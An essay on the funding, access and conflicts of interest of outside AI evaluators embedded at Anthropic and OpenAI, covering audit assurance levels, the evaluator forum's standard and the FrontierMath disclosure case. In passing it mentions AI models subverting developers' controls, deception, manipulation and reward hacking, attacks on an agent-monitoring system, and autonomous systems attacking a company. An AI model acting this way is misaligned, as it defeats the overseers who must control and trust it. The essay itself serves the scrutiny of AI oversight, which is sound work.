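By late 2026, four organisations had agreed to work inside OpenAI, and one of them, METR, had just finished a long assessment of Anthropic. The four are funded in very different ways.

| Evaluator | Main source of money | Recent or planned work inside a company |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Eleven weeks at Anthropic; assessments of a training run and of monitoring at OpenAI |
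| Apollo Research | Generally asks the organisations it works for to pay market rates | Six staff at OpenAI for four months |
| Transluce | A non-profit that takes no payment for its OpenAI pilot | Six weeks at OpenAI from early December |
| Goodfire | Investors, who have included Anthropic | Analysis of the internal workings of OpenAI's models |

METR has not accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier companies. Its supporters include the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so an evaluator can evidently grow quite large without charging the companies it evaluates.

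AI companies give METR a significant quantity of free tokens, the units in which they measure and sell model use. METR uses them for engineering and research as well as for evaluations. Donations don't remove its dependence on access, because donors who want to find out what is happening inside AI companies would have less reason to support an evaluator that the companies had shut out.

Apollo Research, by contrast, argues in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that evaluators should receive fair pay, much as the researchers who audited pymetrics did. It refuses contingent fees, as well as grants and investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also keeps staff off evaluations of any of these organisations in which they have a financial interest. These rules address the obvious abuses, but Apollo still has an interest in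 winning the next contract.

Other evaluators include SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute is also listed among METR's funders, so even public and charitable evaluators are not entirely separate.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research and development. If AI systems can do most of the work of building their successors, capabilities could advance faster than anyone can test them. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's staff reviewed Anthropic's internal data on model performance, computing power and workforce, and interviewed about 15 employees. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models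 About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier rate. But METR disclosed at the start of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, but it also means that Anthropic is most likely to want to remove the evidence that best explains the acceleration.

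METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depended on what was removed. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had set out four criteria for judging redactions: how much the company had removed, whether its stated reasons were good, whether it had balanced its own interests against the public's, and whether the removed text was material. These criteria let METR criticise a redaction without revealing the removed text.

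The same visit produced a disagreement with Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Someone who read only Anthropic's report wouldn't have known that a group with access to the private version disagreed.

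### OpenAI's pilot programme

OpenAI has invited outside groups to test early versions of its models since GPT-4. Companies promised much more in September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the details had alarmed people well outside the field. Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators with employee-level access, and on 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same pledge for OpenAI.

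The programme that OpenAI announced on 16 November is more modest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Each has its own task:

- Apollo will look for signs that models try to subvert their developers' controls. It will examine whether training rewards this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning would notice.
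- METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access, and has a preliminary agreement to assess OpenAI's monitoring as well.
- Transluce will check how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly.
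- Goodfire will analyse models' internal workings to help OpenAI monitor and debug training.

Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI pays for computing and provides devices and desks, but pays Transluce no fee. The staff Transluce sends need OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions.

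Transluce is not allowed to publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will have access to at least one such model, and outsiders have no other way to learn about it. If that model turned out to be the most deceptive one Transluce tested, Transluce would have to leave it out of the public report. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take disputes there too. This is better than reporting only to the managers responsible for the model, though the committee still belongs to the organisation under assessment.

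Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If any other employee approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so that employee couldn't report something awkward without the company knowing. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

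Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. She thinks these conversations matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has overlooked. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

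Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised OpenAI for voluntarily choosing credible partners, but thought the programme plainly fell short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. He noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, which asks for much less, and didn't mention the pledge. Both judgements seem right, since the pilots let outsiders examine things they had rarely been able to examine, but OpenAI has not yet provided the access it promised.

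### Assurance levels for frontier audits

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which promotes outside audits of frontier companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for how much confidence an audit deserves.

| AI Assurance Level (AAL) | What the audit can support | How soon |
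|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Conclusions mainly about a particular system, with heavy reliance on information from the company | The best practice as of January 2026, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | A broader view of risks across the company, with more confidential information and less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Conclusions that take still less on trust | Not yet feasible |
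| AAL-4 | Enough to rule out materially significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

On this scale, no audit sold today would reliably catch a company trying to deceive its auditor. OpenAI's pilots provide more confidential information than most earlier evaluations did, which moves them towards AAL-2. But each pilot has a narrow task, and AAL-2 requires a view of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover security, governance and the internal use of AI, because a model can do harm before its developer releases it.

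The proposal would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, which should include any shares they own. People moving in either direction between auditing and industry would have to wait out a cooling-off period. Brundage and colleagues want other payment models "urgently explored", though they don't demand an immediate end to payment by the companies being audited. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor. But a company could still choose the most lenient auditor, because standard terms would only prevent it from seeking a more lenient contract.

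An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American accounting regulator, would hold audit firms accountable and could cause them to lose their accreditation. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive full reports even when the public got an edited version. An audit's conclusions would lapse when their assumptions stopped being true, which is sensible for systems that can change within days.

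Several of the people behind the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and would presumably carry out some of these audits. They know better than most what an evaluator needs, but they would also gain from a rule requiring companies to admit evaluators. The paper lists their affiliations on its first page.

### The AI Evaluator Forum's rules

Transluce also founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations. Transluce's *Governance* dates the Forum's standard, AEF-1, to December 2025. Evaluators fill in the standard's checklist for each evaluation. Bak-Coleman quotes or describes the clauses on ties and objects to what they leave out.

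| Clause | What the evaluator must confirm or disclose | What it misses, according to Bak-Coleman |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | The company under evaluation did not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator | Control by one of the company's competitors |
| 2.4 | The evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest | No specific question in the checklist would catch a sister's shares in the company |
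| 2.4(3) | Equity stakes, including a competitor's stake in the evaluator | The clause requires disclosure, but doesn't rule out the arrangement |
| 2.4(5) | Whether any staff on the evaluation work for the company or its direct competitors at the same time | Jobs and consulting that ended recently, and job offers that are still open |

Clause 2.4 is broad enough that a scrupulous evaluator would disclose most of these ties anyway. But an evaluator that wants to look independent can answer each narrow question truthfully and decide for itself how to answer the broad one. METR, Transluce and SecureBio have all used the standard.

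The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, a letter published in September 2026, lists five conditions that are useful for assessing what OpenAI has offered.

| Condition in the letter | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|
| Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts. No frontier company owns or governs them, has other significant business with them, or makes payment contingent on findings. | Transluce takes no payment and has editorial control, subject to redactions. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. |
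| Companies admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them report disagreements. | Four organisations, each with its own questions. |
| Evaluators can publish their findings and evidence after limited, temporary redactions, and can speak to the company's board without a filter. | Transluce can go directly to a board committee, but can't publish results about internal-only models. |
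| Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that would survive an unflattering report. | Transluce can take disputes to executives and then to the committee. |
| Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, including frank private conversations with staff. | Transluce reports that its access falls short of this, and Apollo can speak freely only to approved employees. |

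Under all five conditions, the company still chooses the evaluator. A company that declined to invite a critical evaluator back might be retaliating, but it could say that it wanted different expertise, and the second condition would even support that explanation. The letter's signatories, who included Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Joy Buolamwini, described their list as incomplete and wanted somebody to standardise and enforce such conditions.

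### Shared donors, former colleagues and job offers

Bak-Coleman doesn't think the Forum's members are independent enough to set these rules. His paper *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) traces connections among AI companies, charities and the Forum's twelve members. Billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they will do the most good and has spent heavily on AI safety.

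He gives examples of people with ties to several of these organisations. Rajiv Dattani is a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, and was a founding adviser to Transluce. He also signed the Forum's letter as co-founder of AIUC, which certifies and insures AI agents. Page Hedley, who runs a Forum member called Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR.

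Investors' money can also reach an evaluator through donations. METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021. Nothing suggests that Tallinn has tried to influence METR's findings. But the test in METR's own policy, which Bak-Coleman quotes, is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail would have materially less trust in the assessment. This is close to the accountants' test of independence in appearance, and some reasonable outsiders would probably trust the assessment materially less.

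It is harder to say which way these ties would bias an evaluator. A donor with a stake in Anthropic might prefer a favourable report on the company, while one who funds AI safety for fear of a catastrophe might be more interested in an alarming report. Shared donors may have a larger effect on which risks evaluators study. If most of the money comes from people worried about losing control of AI, evaluators will do plenty of work on rogue agents and less on whether a model treats borrowers fairly.

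After Bak-Coleman's first post, people involved with the Forum contacted him and pointed to AEF-1 as their answer. He responded with the list of gaps in it, and with four cases in which he thinks they matter:

- One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR still answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment, which was true.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI, joined METR, and received credit in the Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI. His former job doesn't appear in that report's AEF-1 checklist.
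- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on persuasion and contributed to the safety documentation for its GPT-4o model. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.
- Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and Goodfire is now an assessor for OpenAI, Anthropic's rival.

The job talks are the most serious of these because they took place during the evaluation. From 2029, California's AB 1405 will forbid such talks during the audits it covers. However, Bak-Coleman learned of the talks from METR's own published disclosures, which went beyond what the checklist's question required. This strengthens his criticism of AEF-1 but weakens his criticism of METR. Disclosure still doesn't explain why the person stayed on the project, especially when Apollo's policy is to remove anyone with a financial interest.

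A rule on disclosing past jobs would be easy to write. The journal *PNAS* treats competing interests as relevant if they date from the 48 months before submission. A similar rule would have prompted METR to list Cunningham's time at OpenAI, which is public but which readers of the checklist now have to look up.

If Anthropic still has its stake in Goodfire, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but would not bar the arrangement. As Bak-Coleman acknowledges, the investment doesn't show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A rival's shareholding could just as easily make Goodfire too harsh on OpenAI as too kind. OpenAI has more reason than the public to worry about the stake, since Goodfire's staff will see the inside of its models, but OpenAI signed the agreement anyway.

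A more ordinary worry is that Goodfire may want OpenAI's business. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks "a lot like" contract work, and OpenAI's statement that the findings are mainly for its own researchers supports this view. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire refused because it thought it could be more useful on its own. The refusal suggests that its founders aren't simply chasing money. But it is odd to rely on an evaluator's independent judgement of a company that might one day buy it. Goodfire's safety work at OpenAI can be valuable even if nobody treats it as an independent check.

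### What the evaluators can reply

METR has a strong answer to the charge that it can't risk offending AI companies. On 8 May 2026, it published a review of the February version of Anthropic's risk report. METR (2026) wrote that it didn't think the report "adequately supports its conclusion", and complained that a survey of employees had too few respondents and badly framed questions. Three months later, METR's staff began their eleven weeks at Anthropic.

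In October METR announced that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new weaknesses. The following month OpenAI named METR as an embedded assessor.

These cases show that a company will sometimes invite a critic back, but they don't test its tolerance for criticism very hard. A company has good reason to want to know about holes in its monitoring, and can fix them. A poorly argued report is embarrassing but doesn't stop a product from going on sale. Nobody yet knows whether a company would invite METR back after METR publicly concluded that the company's next model was too dangerous to release.

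Evaluators can also reply that few people have the necessary skills, and that many of those people have worked for the companies. METR lists only 25 people as technical staff. If it had to exclude everyone who had worked for any frontier developer in the past four years, it might struggle to find people who know how such a company trains a model. Brundage and colleagues count the shortage of qualified auditors among the most urgent problems, though they also want cooling-off periods.

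This is a reasonable argument against banning former employees, but it doesn't apply to disclosure. The 48-month rule at *PNAS* only requires authors to declare their ties. METR could list every past employer of everyone on an assessment without losing any staff. It could also keep somebody negotiating for a job at the company off that assessment, which would leave it one person short for a few weeks.

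Evaluators revealed many of these ties themselves, which counts somewhat in their favour. Much of what Bak-Coleman found came from staff biographies, funding pages and disclosure sections, so an evaluator that published nothing would have given him less to criticise. If readers punish evaluators for disclosing their ties, evaluators will disclose less. But readers can rely on disclosure only if it comes in time, as a well-known case shows.

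### FrontierMath and late disclosure

In November 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about a quarter of them, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch revealed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and had promised verbally not to train its models on them.

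Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and admitted that it should have bargained harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. It promised to inform future contributors about funding and data access from the start.

Epoch also set aside 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive. This was the more useful change because it let Epoch check the promise not to train on the problems. If a model had learned the answers to the problems OpenAI held, it should do noticeably worse on the ones held back. No one has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, but for a while outsiders had little way to tell whether it had.

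When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch ran its own test and reported a score of about 10%, lower than the score from OpenAI's test in December. This shows that Epoch was willing to publish a result unfavourable to OpenAI, its funder. The gap doesn't prove that the earlier score was wrong, because OpenAI had tested a different version of the model and the two tests used different sets of problems.

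Epoch's mistake was to sign a contract that restricted what it could say about the contract. Apollo seems to have learned from cases like this. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI still partly controls when findings are published, since its principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026). A delay of a few weeks is reasonable for a security hole, but it would be harder to defend if the company released the model in the meantime.

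### What readers can check

Access gives an evaluator the chance to find evidence, but readers need to see what it found to decide whether to believe its conclusions. The fact that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, for example, shows only that METR was well placed to find things out.

METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving rests largely on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny reports that since October 2025 the scores have grown at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the figure falls to 1.4.

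Because METR published all of these numbers, readers can see that "about twice as fast" depends a good deal on which companies' models they count. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. A sceptic can argue for either explanation without inside access to Anthropic.

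METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. This estimate is much harder for readers to dispute because it is a judgement based on confidential evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations. Readers can consider METR's uncertainty and its record, but they otherwise have to trust its judgement.

| Statement in an evaluator's report | What an outsider can do about it |
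|---|---|
| A released model failed a test | Repeat the test, if the report gives the method |
| An internal model failed a test | Wait for the company to release the model, or rely on another evaluator with access |
| A conclusion rests on redacted evidence | See whether the evaluator says how much depends on it |
| The company refused a request for access | Judge what the missing material might have shown |
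| The evaluator had no conflicts of interest | Search staff biographies and funders, as Bak-Coleman did |

Outsiders are least able to check internal models and redacted evidence, which are also the main reasons for sending evaluators inside. Publishing everything isn't realistic, because some of the evidence would help a competitor or an attacker. In Gujarat, engineering colleges rechecked some of the auditors' readings, so the public didn't have to take measurements itself. Something similar could work for frontier companies if a second evaluator, chosen by neither the company nor the first evaluator, saw the same unredacted material and reported whether it supported the published conclusion.

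OpenAI's four pilots don't provide this. Apollo and METR will both look for misbehaviour during training, so their findings may overlap, but each has its own questions and access, and OpenAI agreed to both.
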